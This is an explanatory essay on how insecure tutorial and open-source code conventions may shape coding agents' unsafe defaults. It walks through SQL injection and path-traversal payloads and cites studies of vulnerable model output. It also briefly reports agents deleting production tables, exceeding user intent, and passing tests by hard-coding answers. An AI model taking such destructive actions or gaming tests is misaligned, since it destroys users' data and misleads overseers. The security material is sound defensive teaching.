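# How open-source coding conventions in training data produce unsafe agent defaults in production

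## What an agent's default is and why the setting matters

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop to finish a software task. The model learned to program largely from public material, such as GitHub repositories, tutorials, documentation, and question-and-answer sites. People wrote much of that material to teach one thing or to start a new project, and they left out what those purposes didn't require, especially security and failure handling. Companies now run agents on systems that hold their customers' data. When an agent writes insecure code there, or deletes something it should have kept, a common explanation is that the model learned habits from teaching examples and repeats them where they do harm. *GoodVibe* (2026), a paper on training models to write safer code, traces insecure answers to pretraining on collections full of "insecure, incomplete,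 or context-dependent code". The explanation is plausible, but it combines several claims, some better supported than others.

### One endpoint in two settings

The program below is a web endpoint, an address on a server that runs code when a browser requests it. It uses Flask, a popular Python framework for websites, and returns the books that match a title.

```python
from flask import Flask, request
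import sqlite3

app = Flask(__name__)

@app.route("/books")
def find_books():
    title = request.args["title"]
    db = sqlite3.connect("library.db")
    rows = db.execute("SELECT * FROM books WHERE title = '" + title + "'").fetchall()
    return {"books": rows}

if __name__ == "__main__":
    app.run(debug=True)
```

*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers on the quality of generated code, uses a similar endpoint, which registers new users, to illustrate what goes wrong. It labels three defects, including an unsafe query, but does not label the `debug=True` on the code's last line.

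The line that begins with `rows` inserts the visitor's text directly into a command in SQL, the language of databases. The only visitor on a learner's laptop is the learner, but on a public server somebody will eventually request the title `' OR 1=1 --`. The quotation mark closes the title early, `1=1` is true of every row, and the two dashes turn the remainder into a comment, so the database returns the whole table. With a little more work, an attacker can use the same method to read other tables, including one that holds passwords. This is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard list of types of software weakness.

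A programmer's blog post, *SQL placeholders and Python* (2025), describes how such code goes from harmless to risky when its setting changes. The programmer had written scripts that searched a home library by joining strings, for one user on one computer. When the programmer mentioned a plan to put the database on a server, readers sent warnings. Given an injected condition, an old script printed every book in the library, while the new version, which used placeholders, printed a blank line. A placeholder is a question mark in the query. The database receives the visitor's text separately and treats it only as a value. The safe form is hardly longer than the unsafe one, and *Extract placeholders howto from sqlite3 tutorial* (Aasland, Gerlach and Melotti, 2022) added a line to Python's documentation telling readers always to use it.

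The last line of the endpoint turns on debug mode. When the program hits an error it does not handle, Flask shows the details in the browser, along with a console that can run Python. This helps learners, but on a live server it gives strangers a way to run code on the machine, protected only by a PIN. Flask's *Debugging Application Errors* calls it a major security risk. Bandit's *B201*, a rule in a static analyser (a program that looks for faults in code without running it), rates the setting as high severity and lists it as the probable cause of the 2015 breach at Patreon, the membership platform. Yet `app.run(debug=True)` also appears on Flask's *Development Server* page, as an alternative to the command Flask recommends for starting a program during development. The warning is near the top of that page and is lost when someone copies only the line.

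The third fault is missing error handling. A search for a title with an apostrophe breaks the query, and nothing catches the error. This is useful in a lesson, because the learner reads the message and fixes the code. On a live server with debug mode on, the same apostrophe brings up the debugger, so the three faults are worse together than apart. Missing error handling can also leave data inconsistent. The endpoint that He and colleagues print adds a new user to a spreadsheet file and then to the database; if the second step fails, the two no longer match.

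Good tutorials contain hazards too. *Define and Access the Database*, in Flask's official tutorial, gives learners an `init-db` command that creates tables for users and posts. The SQL file it runs starts by dropping any existing tables with those names. In a new project there is nothing to drop, and the learner can rerun the command for a clean start. On a live database, the same command would delete every user and post without a confirmation prompt, then print a message that it had initialised the database.

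Tutorial code is code published to teach or demonstrate one thing, usually without security or failure handling. A greenfield repository is a new project with no users, no stored data and no older code to stay compatible with. Production is the live system, with real users, real data and possible attackers.

| | Lesson or greenfield repository | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | None, or sample rows that anyone can recreate | Records that may exist nowhere else |
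| Users | The author | Many people, who enter things the author did not foresee |
| Attackers | Nobody outside can reach the program | Anyone who can reach the server may probe it |
| Credentials | A password for one toy database | Keys that people and services share, some of which open other systems |
| Older versions | One version runs | Old copies keep running while new ones start, on the same database |
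| Mistakes | Delete the folder and begin again | Some actions are final |

The row on older versions is the least obvious. Suppose a developer writes a migration, a scripted change to a database's structure, that renames a column from `name` to `full_name`. In a greenfield repository, the developer changes the code at the same time and everything works. In production, copies of the old program are still running, and their queries for `name` fail until the last copy shuts down. The migration contains no security flaw, and every test of the new code may pass.

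### How a model becomes an agent

Developers build a code model in stages. In pretraining, they train it on enormous amounts of text and code, adjusting it to give a higher probability to whatever came next in each document. That objective rewards accurate prediction of an unsafe line as much as accurate prediction of a safe one. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes the training data for one recent model: GitHub code in 370 programming languages, including about 600 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) arranged by whole repository, plus web pages on subjects such as programming and education. Another model rewrote the web pages to remove advertisements and stray formatting.

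Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on selected examples, preferences or rewards. The Qwen team used worked examples of agents completing tasks, and answers to coding questions, filtered for correctness and security. Many of the examples came from an earlier Qwen model, so at this stage, too, the model learns from more than public code.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. For software engineering, the Qwen team rewarded the agent for completing the task and penalized it for running too long or calling tools in the wrong format. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes a similar goal for GPT-5-Codex, which learned to run tests repeatedly until they passed. The Qwen tasks ran in containers, which are isolated software environments. An agent that wrecks one harms nobody, and developers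 can recreate it from a stored image for the next attempt. So reinforcement learning, too, can take place in a setting closer to the left-hand column of the table than to the right.

The finished model still only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's Codex turns it into an agent. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, one of which runs shell commands. When the model outputs a command, the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary message. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) defines such agents as acting with the privileges of the user or automated pipeline that started them.

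Codex also gives the model a brief description of its surroundings. The opening messages cover which folders the model may write to, whether it has network access, when to ask permission, the current folder and the type of shell. Users can add instructions, but if they do not mention that the project's database is live, the model has to infer it from the files it reads.

A default is what a model writes or does when the request does not specify which of several workable options to use. For example, someone who asks for an endpoint that finds books by title leaves open whether to build the database query by joining strings or by using placeholders, since both find the book. The default comes from the model's prior, which is the set of probabilities it gives to the options before the details of the case shift them.

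A little arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows why the strength of the prior matters. Say a model favours the joined string by odds of 9 to 1. It then reads a deployment file and a table of customers, and these cues favour the placeholder by a factor of 3:

odds after the cues = 9 × 1/3 = 3

The model has adjusted in the right direction, but it still writes the unsafe query three times out of four. Cues would have to shift the odds by more than a factor of 9 to make the safe query more likely than the unsafe one. Real models do not do this calculation explicitly, but it shows that an agent can respond to the setting without responding enough.

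Measuring a default requires careful wording of the request. *CIPHER* (2026), a test of cryptographic code, uses insecure, neutral and secure versions of its prompts. The neutral versions specify "production-ready" code and give no guidance on cryptography. An answer counts as vulnerable if it leaves out a step that security depends on, unless the prompt assigned that step elsewhere. The rule is strict but fair for this purpose, because a developer who sent the neutral prompt would receive the code without that step.

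### The causal claim and its rivals

The claim that public coding conventions produce unsafe agents consists of four links:

1. Unsafe patterns are common in public code.
2. Training turns those patterns into defaults.
3. Agents do not adjust their defaults enough to the setting.
4. Changing the training changes the default.

Any of them can fail while the others hold. For instance, a pattern can be notorious without being common. *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery* (2017) searched 64,415 PHP codebases on GitHub for close matches to vulnerable snippets from popular tutorials and found 117 vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that flaws in tutorials resemble flaws in real projects, but poor evidence that such flaws are widespread. However, the search would have missed looser imitations of the snippets.

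A common pattern in training data does not have to become a model's default. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026) compares human and model code for the same tasks, scoring each by its share of secure patterns minus its share of insecure ones. Human code scored 0.12 and model code 0.40. If models reproduced the average of what people write, the scores should have been close. Models did worse on one family of patterns, writing secret keys directly into the program more often than people did. He and colleagues found ten papers that associate vulnerable training examples with insecure output, but few studies that change one property of the training data while holding everything else fixed. Without such studies, a resemblance between training data and output does not show that one caused the other.

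Two experiments give conflicting evidence on whether agents adjust to their setting. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tested six commercial models and found that a general request for secure code substantially raised the share of safe answers. The models could evidently write safer code but did not do so unasked. *Broken by Default* (2026) found that an explicit security prompt helped by only 4 percentage points on average and had no measurable effect on memory-allocation tasks. The paper attributes this to training data, arguing that models learned to omit the relevant check because most C code online lacks it. The researchers inferred this from the pattern of failures and did not retrain a model to test it. Both experiments also told the model to be careful, whereas a live system usually offers only hints, so the improvement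 in the first experiment doesn't establish what an agent does when nobody mentions security.

The last link is the one developers can act on, but it is easy to read too much into success there. If cleaning the pretraining data makes a default safer, the data probably contributed to the unsafe default. Fine-tuning that makes the default safer shows only that fine-tuning works, because a model can unlearn a habit wherever it came from.

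One of at least three other explanations for what agents do in production is the reward for finishing tasks. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), some training runs that pass every test do so by hard-coding answers or bypassing a mechanism, so a model rewarded for passing can learn shortcuts that no tutorial contains. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes Codex models as more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered the user's edits. OpenAI addressed this in reinforcement learning by having a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarding the model for leaving them alone. The tendency has also changed between releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, at low absolute rates, while OpenAI found the later GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6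 Sol to take potentially destructive actions. Public code as a whole changes slowly, so later training seems a more likely cause of these differences, though OpenAI publishes too little about its data to confirm this.

Excessive permissions are another candidate. In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) describe three developers who had switched off command approvals on machines that held credentials for production databases. Two of their agents ran `DROP TABLE`, the SQL command that deletes a table, on production systems. Both tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, so nobody lost anything, but no control in place would have distinguished a scratch table from a vital one. Salomon et al. work for a security vendor and cannot release the underlying records, so the case illustrates the risk but doesn't show how common the arrangement is. An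 OpenAI employee quoted by Willison (2026) found a similar pattern after reports of deleted files, with most cases involving full access and no sandbox.

Some tools destroy data without asking. The Flask command above is one, and `rm -rf` is another. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* points out that `rm -rf` deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash. A person who types the wrong folder name loses the files, just as an agent does.

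These explanations don't all apply to the same failures. Permissions and tools help explain why a bad command did damage, but they explain little about why a model joined strings in a query, which requires no special access or dangerous tool. The main candidates for explaining insecure code are the corpus and the later training, while all of the explanations could apply to destructive commands. Some experiments could separate them. Narrower credentials or a confirmation step should prevent the damage even if the model attempts the same commands as before. If the reward is responsible, the attempts should become more or less frequent during reinforcement learning, with the pretraining data unchanged.

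## Where unsafe patterns come from in public code

The causal claim starts from the premise that unsafe patterns are common in public code. *Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest history of a single pattern. It follows a small file server through fifteen years of shared snippets, answers and courses, and reports successful attacks on copies of 1,756 projects that contained the server's code.

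### The file-server snippet

The snippet is for Node.js, a system that runs JavaScript on servers. It is meant to send visitors files from one public folder. A shortened version, without the import lines, looks like this:

```javascript
http.createServer((req, res) => {
  const wanted = url.parse(req.url).pathname;
  const file = path.join(process.cwd(), wanted);
  res.end(fs.readFileSync(file));
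}).listen(8080);
```

Suppose the program runs in `/home/myapp`. When a visitor requests `/logo.png`, `path.join` produces `/home/myapp/logo.png` and the server returns the picture. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so `path.join` turns a request for `/../../etc/passwd` into `/etc/passwd`, which is outside the public folder and lists the accounts on a Unix system. This attack is called path traversal (CWE-22). An attacker can also use it to read `/proc/self/environ`, which contains the program's environment variables, often including passwords and keys. Another target is `/dev/urandom`, which produces random bytes endlessly. Versions of the snippet that read the whole file before responding will run out of memory and crash.

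Most of the patches that Akhoundali and colleagues generated added only five lines of code to reject any request containing two dots.

The oldest copy found is a 2010 gist, a short piece of code on GitHub's snippet-sharing service. It has 543 stars and 204 forks (personal copies), which is a lot for a gist. In 2012 a commenter warned that the code was vulnerable. Another raised the same concern in 2014, and somebody replied that they had tested the code and it was safe. When another warning appeared in 2018, someone replied that the commenter had misunderstood.

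By 2015 the snippet was in a community-written document for Mozilla developers, where it remained until 2022. It appeared in a Stack Overflow answer late in 2015. That page has more than 758,000 views, and people have edited the answer several times without removing the flaw. Under a different question, a developer suspected the problem in 2016 but could not demonstrate it, so readers assumed the code was safe. Several Node.js courses also taught the snippet.

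The researchers think the testers missed the flaw because of their tools. Most people would try the attack in a browser or with curl, a command-line program for web requests. Both simplify the address before sending it, so `/../../etc/passwd` becomes `/etc/passwd`. The server looks for that path inside the public folder and finds nothing, so it appears safe. Attackers can write their own client, or run curl with the `--path-as-is` option, which sends the address unchanged. Although the testers were more careful than people who simply copied the code, their results helped the flaw persist.

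To find out how far the pattern had spread, the researchers searched GitHub for words that the snippet usually contains and found 40,546 projects. Semgrep, a static analyser, flagged 8,397 files as vulnerable, and 4,489 of those ran automatically in a container. The researchers then planted a file outside the public folder and tried to fetch it through the server, which worked for 1,756 of the 4,489.

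That figure contains no false alarms, but it is too low. When the researchers manually ran the 30 most popular projects that had failed to start, nine were vulnerable. They sent full details to 464 projects, and 63 fixed the flaw.

GitHub had about 254 million public repositories at the time, so 1,756 is a tiny share. The share of handwritten file servers that leave out the check would be more useful for understanding a model's default. The scan doesn't provide it because the search words also match programs that do other things, so the 33,436 files that Semgrep passed can't all be counted as safe file servers.

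Some maintainers did not think the flaw mattered. Maintainers closed 24 proposed fixes, two of them with the explanation that the code was only for development and never ran in production. A third maintainer used the server only for testing. The researchers respond that an attacker on the network can reach a development server too. Three replies are very few, but they illustrate how a model could miss where code is meant to run. The maintainers knew this, but the file need not mention it, so their test server can look just like a public one in a training corpus.

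### What chatbots wrote

Akhoundali and colleagues also asked eight chatbots to write a static file server without third-party libraries. They collected ten answers from each chatbot for each version of the request and attacked them all.

| Request | Vulnerable answers |
|---|---|
| No mention of security | 76 of 80 |
| Follow-up asking the chatbot to secure its code | 42 of 80 |
| Security requested from the start | 56 of 80 |

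GPT-3.5 and Copilot's "balanced" mode never produced a safe version. The ban on libraries probably made the results worse, since developers can normally use a maintained package for this job. The 95% in the first row is therefore not an estimate of how often ordinary users received a vulnerable server.

The researchers conclude that the chatbots learned the pattern from public code. The results fit that conclusion, but joining the folder to the requested name is also the most obvious way to write this program, so a model might arrive at it without copying anyone, as whoever wrote the first version presumably did. Nobody tested this by retraining a model without the snippet. Outsiders cannot look for the snippet in the training data of most commercial models either, because the sources are undisclosed, which He and colleagues point out makes it impossible to trace an output reliably. Akhoundali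 and colleagues themselves could not tell whether the repositories or the teaching material had more influence.

These chatbots are several generations old, and nobody appears to have repeated the same test on current models. The nearest substitute is *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026), which gave 32 models 119 short programming tasks that did not mention security, then attacked the resulting code. The newest flagship models from OpenAI and DeepSeek were much better than earlier versions at avoiding path traversal vulnerabilities. Among the other newest models, at least half of each one's working answers were vulnerable to it. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), which tested several models, likewise found that they struggled most with cleaning up file names and paths.

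The weakness persists in some families of models newer than the chatbots in the original test, but not in all of them. Their developers probably train on much of the same public code, which suggests that a developer can remove the weakness through its choice of data or later training. De Moura and colleagues also noticed C and C++ answers that reproduced an existing code example for unpacking archives, which is a more direct sign of copying than a mistake many programmers could make independently.

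### Insecure answers on Stack Overflow

One well-documented snippet is little evidence of how common unsafe code is overall. Researchers have looked for broader evidence on Stack Overflow, the largest question-and-answer site for programmers. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, reviewed 42 studies of flaws in code posted there and revisited six of them with newer data.

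Estimates of the share of code snippets that are insecure vary enormously. *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (2019) found 99 vulnerable snippets among 72,483 that also appeared in GitHub projects, while *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019) judged 1,319 of 3,121 snippets insecure. Rahman, Farhana and Imtiaz's search of Python answers and *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), a study of Android code, fall between the two. The figures below for both come from *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* (2024), and those for Zhang and colleagues' study of C and C++ come from Jallow and Bugiel.

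| Snippets | How the researchers counted | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|
| 72,483 in C++, also present on GitHub | Manual review | 0.14% |
| 529,054 in Python | Text search for six insecure practices | 0.7% |
| 646,716 in C and C++, at least five lines long | Cppcheck, a static analyser | 1.8% |
| 3,834 security-related, for Android | Machine-learning classifier | 30% |
| 3,121 using security libraries, with near-copies elsewhere on the site | Inspection | 42% |

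Much of the difference comes from what each study included. A snippet that sorts a list cannot misuse encryption, so adding thousands of such snippets lowers the unsafe share without making any encryption code safer. The last two rows are more relevant to a model's defaults, because a model writing encryption code presumably draws mainly on examples of encryption. However, the 42% figure comes from code that people post repeatedly and may not hold for security code in general.

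Even rare flaws can spread when developers copy code. The 99 flawed C++ snippets turned up in 2,859 GitHub projects, and *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery* confirmed that eight web applications had copied an SQL injection flaw from the same tutorial. Insecure Android snippets from Stack Overflow reached 196,403 apps on Google Play, so unsafe code also appears in products with users, not only in demonstrations.

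How unsafe the code appears also depends on whether a study counts snippets or questions. In the Python study, 0.7% of snippets were unsafe, but 18.1% of questions had at least one insecure answer. When Jallow and Bugiel repeated the search on data from 2022, the share of questions with an insecure answer fell to 4.9%. But the number of snippets open to code injection rose from 2,319 to 5,734, even though the total number of snippets that met the selection rules fell by more than half.

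The results of the other replications were just as unstable. Jallow and Bugiel counted 30,254 flagged snippets in C and C++, up from 11,748 in the original study. Part of the rise may be because they used a newer version of Cppcheck and a different way of recognising the language. About four-fifths of the flagged snippets had never been revised.

Jallow and Bugiel also tested DICOS, a tool that infers from later edits whether a snippet was insecure. Its developers had reported that 91% of the posts it flagged were insecure, but on newer data the figure was 11%. Jallow and Bugiel attribute the fall to changes on the site. However, even on the original data, the published tool flagged more than twice as many posts as its developers had reported, so problems with the tool may account for part of the fall.

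When Jallow and Bugiel reran an earlier study's analysis of 336,643 JavaScript snippets, they found that 45.5% broke no rule in ESLint, a program that checks code for errors and style. The earlier study had reported a violation in every snippet because it counted ESLint's failures to parse code, which are common with fragments, as violations. Style accounted for 82.9% of the violations it reported, including missing semicolons and the wrong kind of quotation mark.

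Cryptography was the exception to these changes. Jallow and Bugiel tracked 2,370 snippets from the Android study over seven years, and only nine went from insecure to secure. They suggest that few readers know enough to spot and correct such mistakes. A model developer who downloads a newer copy of the site would therefore get nearly the same insecure encryption examples as before, plus any added since.

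### Flaws in training collections

Training corpora can include more than Stack Overflow. The Stack v2, a public dataset that researchers assembled for training code models, contains GitHub issues, pull requests, notebooks and documentation as well as repositories, according to *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025). A model trained on it can therefore learn from people's arguments about code, perhaps including arguments that ended in the wrong conclusion.

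Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, audited the collection without running or analysing any code. They matched its roughly 583 million distinct file versions against the public history of open-source projects to see which ones had newer versions. About 17% did, and about 17% of those had received a bug fix, judging by words such as "fix" or "error" in the commit message. They read 20 of these messages and found three that did not clearly describe a fix.

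They then searched for security flaws in the smaller, cleaned edition of the collection, which has about 87 million file versions. They found 19,944 versions, about 0.02% of the total, with a known vulnerability that a later version fixed. These vulnerabilities covered 6,947 distinct CVEs, which are public identifiers for individual reported flaws.

That percentage is a poor measure of how much insecure code a model is trained on. The method finds a flaw only if somebody reported it, somebody else fixed it, and the message included its number. A vulnerable file server in a student's repository would rarely meet any of these conditions. Scanning the code directly gives much higher figures. Bandit flagged about 6% of the functions in CodeSearchNet, another public collection. Jahanshahi and Mockus recommend replacing old files with their repaired versions, but acknowledge that nobody has directly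 tested whether flaws in the collection cause flaws in a model's output.

Analysers raise false alarms and miss real flaws. Akhoundali and colleagues were able to run 4,489 of the file servers flagged as vulnerable, and their attack worked on only 39% of them. Some of the rest may be vulnerable to a different attack, but many were probably false alarms. Missed flaws can be a bigger problem. De Moura and colleagues cite a test of code written by GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL, another analyser, found the expected weakness in 18% of samples, while human reviewers found it in 74%.

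The gap persists with recent tools. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), Semgrep flagged only 32.4% of one DeepSeek model's web applications that the researchers had successfully attacked. Across the study, the analysers' warnings identified insecure code barely better than chance. These last two tests used code written by models, and analysers may do better or worse on code written by people. Still, the true share of unsafe functions in a corpus could be well above or below 6%.

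### What public code leaves out

All these counts cover only code that is faulty in itself, not code that is correct in one setting and disastrous in another. Flask's `init-db` command drops tables by design, so there is no weakness for a scan to flag. Whether a model learns to use such a command carefully may depend on how often its training data includes the command in projects with data to lose.

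The usual argument is that public code is a selective sample. People freely publish demonstrations, coursework and new projects, often because they want to show the code. Companies mostly keep the details of their live systems private. A public repository may contain the migration that renames a column from `name` to `full_name`. It is less likely to contain the instructions to add the new column first, run both versions of the program for a week, take a backup and get a colleague's approval before removing the old one. The rules about who may access the production database are usually private too. Training data drawn from public code would then include many such commands but few of the precautions that go with them.

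Some evidence supports the public half of this argument. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that 58% of the file versions in The Stack v2, and 53% in its cleaned edition, were first versions that nobody had ever modified. They take this as a sign of little or no use, since working code rarely comes out right the first time. They acknowledge that this is an inference, and some files never need to change. *Recipe for Discovery* (2025) classified 42.1% of repositories affiliated with the University of California as educational and 42.9% as software development. *Who Do You Think You Are?* (2025) examined 36,226 research software repositories and described the most common kind as having one developer, three commits (saved sets of changes) and no current activity.

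Universities produce more coursework and abandoned research code than other organisations, so these samples can't represent GitHub as a whole. *World of Code* (2020), which describes a broader archive of public version histories, reports over a million projects with words such as "homework" or "tutorial" attached to them, but calls this a small fraction of the archive. A keyword search would miss unlabelled demonstrations, but the result still gives reason not to assume that teaching material dominates.

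Counting repositories can also mislead, because a large, well-maintained project may contain thousands of files and a homework assignment only three. Demonstration code could therefore make up a much smaller share of training text than of repositories, or a larger share if model developers give tutorials extra weight. Nobody seems to have published its share of the training text for a major model.

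There is even less data for the private half of the argument, the claim that models rarely see companies' internal procedures, staged migrations and access rules. No study appears to have compared these with public code. *GitHub Repositories with Links to Academic Papers* (2020) repeats a common view that many active projects do part of their development outside GitHub, but only as a possible explanation for low activity. The claim is plausible, but some mature open-source projects publish upgrade instructions and careful migrations, and a model may learn a good deal from those. A company with both public and private repositories could test the claim fairly easily by counting how often migrations that delete data come with a backup step in each kind of repository.

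## How training turns a common pattern into a default

Even if unsafe code is common in a model's training data, the model won't necessarily write it at the same rate. How often it does depends on the pretraining objective, how much information the request gives about the setting, and how the surrounding software selects one answer from the many the model could produce.

### From frequencies to probabilities

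Pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. Training lowers the average penalty over the whole corpus.

Take the library endpoint again, at the point where the program puts the title into the query. Say that 60% of similar programs in the corpus join strings there and 40% use a placeholder. If the model gives string-joining a probability of q, its average penalty is

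L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when q is 0.6, which matches the corpus. A model that used the placeholder nine times out of ten (q = 0.1) would be much safer, but its penalty would be 1.42. Pretraining therefore pulls the model towards the frequencies in its corpus and penalises it for being safer.

### Averaging over settings

The frequencies that matter are those that hold given everything the model has read so far. A request for a book search rarely says whether the code is for a lesson or a live site, so the model's prediction has to cover both. If s stands for the setting, the probability of a piece of code is an average over settings:

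p(code | prompt) = Σₛ p(s | prompt) × p(code | prompt, s)

The first factor on the right is the weight the prompt gives to each setting, and the second is how often people write that code in that setting.

Here is an invented example. Of all the text that resembles the request, 90% is tutorial code, which is unsafe 60% of the time, and 10% is production code, which is unsafe 5% of the time. The model's unsafe share is then

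0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.545

Now the model reads a deployment file that makes the two settings equally likely:

0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325

The unsafe share falls from 54.5% to 32.5%, which is a real improvement but still far above the 5% that is normal in production.

In the example so far, the software draws answers at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Many tests of code models set the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero, so the software always picks the more likely option.

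| | Weight on tutorials | Unsafe answers, drawn at random | Unsafe answers, always taking the likelier option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 90% | 54.5% | 100% |
| Deployment file | 50% | 32.5% | 0% |

At temperature zero, the model always gives the likelier answer, so a small majority becomes a fixed default and a modest cue can reverse it completely. In this example, the default switches when the weight on tutorials falls below about 82%. A cue that is twice as common in production code as in tutorials makes the two options equally likely. With random sampling, the same cue would only lower the unsafe share from 54.5% to 50%. A test at temperature zero therefore counts the prompts for which the unsafe answer is likelier, which can differ a good deal from how often users receive unsafe code.

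The formula also distinguishes two faults that look the same in a model's output. The model may give too much weight to the wrong setting, in which case better cues will help. Or the unsafe pattern may be just as common in production code, so information about the setting won't help.

Real models are more complicated than this example. They have no labelled list of settings, and there are many more than two settings and more than two ways to write a query. Models also produce code token by token, so taking the most likely token at every step does not always produce the most likely program. The example also covers only pretraining. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can change both factors in the formula before anyone uses the model.

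### Does surrounding code shift the answer?

If the formula is roughly right, changing the code around a task should change what a model writes, even when the task stays the same. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's original Codex model (not the current agent of the same name), reports an early test of this. The researchers asked for correct code but included example code in the prompt, some of it with subtle bugs such as off-by-one errors. Codex wrote buggier code after the buggy examples. The researchers thought it unlikely that unfamiliar input had simply confused the model, since such mistakes are common on GitHub.

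*Inverse Scaling* (2023) attributes the result to the training objective. Buggy code in the corpus probably tends to be followed by more buggy code, so a good predictor continues a buggy prompt with more bugs. Larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code overall, but the gap in correctness between clean and buggy prompts grew with size, as this explanation would predict.

In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare and Nagappan (2022) took C and C++ projects in which a programmer had once introduced a vulnerability and had Copilot continue the code from just before that point. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code about 33% of the time and the later fix about 25% of the time. The rest of its output matched neither. Asare and Nagappan concluded that Copilot was not as bad as the human developers, but the comparison favors Copilot because they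 chose only cases in which the human had failed. Copilot reproduced older vulnerabilities more often. Perhaps the training data held more copies of them, or perhaps old code in the prompt led Copilot to follow older practices; the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

This weakness persisted in models for several years. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao et al., 2023) found that potential bugs in an unfinished program sharply reduced the quality of completions, and that later attempts at correction recovered only part of the lost quality. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) describes GPT-3.5 restoring the original bug in code with a history of faults.

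Two studies from November 2026 use working exploits to decide whether code is safe. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) built two sets of tasks. In the first set, an agent had to write a new web application in a repository that already held up to five others. The new application did not depend on the existing ones, and the prompt did not mention them. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each existing application and compared both with an empty repository.

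Across three agents, insecure neighbours lowered the secure-and-working rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. The total gap of 7.8 points is modest, but it appeared even though the agents did not need to look at the neighbours.

In the second set, the agents did need the surrounding code. The researchers took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory flaw had once existed, removed the code there, and asked agents to write the missing code. Each project had similar code elsewhere, which the researchers made either safe or unsafe. They counted a result as secure if the project compiled and the input that had triggered the old flaw no longer triggered it.

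All five agents did worse beside unsafe code than beside safe code, by 25 to 49 points and by 35.4 on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 91% beside safe code and 42% beside unsafe code. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 showed the same effect.

Sun and colleagues deliberately chose places with a close parallel elsewhere in the project. Most edits have no such parallel, so the 35.4-point gap is not an estimate for ordinary work. The gap also combines the harm from unsafe examples with the help from safe ones, because the study had no neutral version of these projects for comparison.

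The other study, *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), has more tasks and finds smaller effects. Its 145 tasks come from real vulnerabilities in 51 projects. Adding one insecure example to the model's context raised the share of working but vulnerable code by 6.3 percentage points, even when the context also included the proper safeguard. Hiding a safeguard lowered the secure rate by up to 8.1 percentage points.

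One of these tasks uses libjpeg-turbo, an image library with separate readers for several file formats. Most of the readers reject an image with a width or height of zero, but the GIF reader once did not, and such a file made it divide by zero. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 to rewrite that part of the GIF reader. When they showed the model other code from the library without the check, an attack with a zero-width GIF succeeded in every run. When they showed it the reader for Targa images, which has the check, the model added the same check to the GIF reader, and its code was safe every time.

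Agents seem to pick up a specific way of doing a specific job from the code around them. *Inverse Scaling* instead treats bad code nearby as evidence of a careless author, which should make the model less careful in general. The new results fit that explanation poorly. When Sun and colleagues surrounded the task with applications whose flaws could not occur in that task, the effects were small and inconsistent. Yu and colleagues found that security-themed code from an unrelated project had almost no effect.

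Instructions change how strongly agents follow the code around them. When agents in the C and C++ tasks were told to follow the repository's style, they wrote safe code 39 to 55 percentage points more often beside safe code than beside unsafe code. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code, or a general reminder about security, narrowed the gap to between 11 and 32 points. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote safe code every time beside safe code and 68% of the time beside unsafe code. In the web tasks, the warning also reduced the benefit of safe surrounding code, so the agents appear to have relied less on all existing code instead of distinguishing safe code from unsafe code.

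An agent can only follow what it reads, and Yu and colleagues found that the agent saw the relevant safeguard in just 27% to 36% of the 1,305 runs they examined. About half of their tasks came from repositories that already contained an unsafe example of the same kind that no one had planted.

The causal claim denies, among other things, that agents adjust to their surroundings, and these experiments show that they do. But the researchers varied how safe the neighbouring code was, not whether the system was live. An agent that copies the code around it will write bad code in a neglected production system, even though it will write good code in a well-kept demonstration. The results also do not show which stage of training produced this habit. Either predicting the next line of a consistent repository or fine-tuning on changes that match the surrounding code would teach it.

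### Recognising a flaw and still writing it

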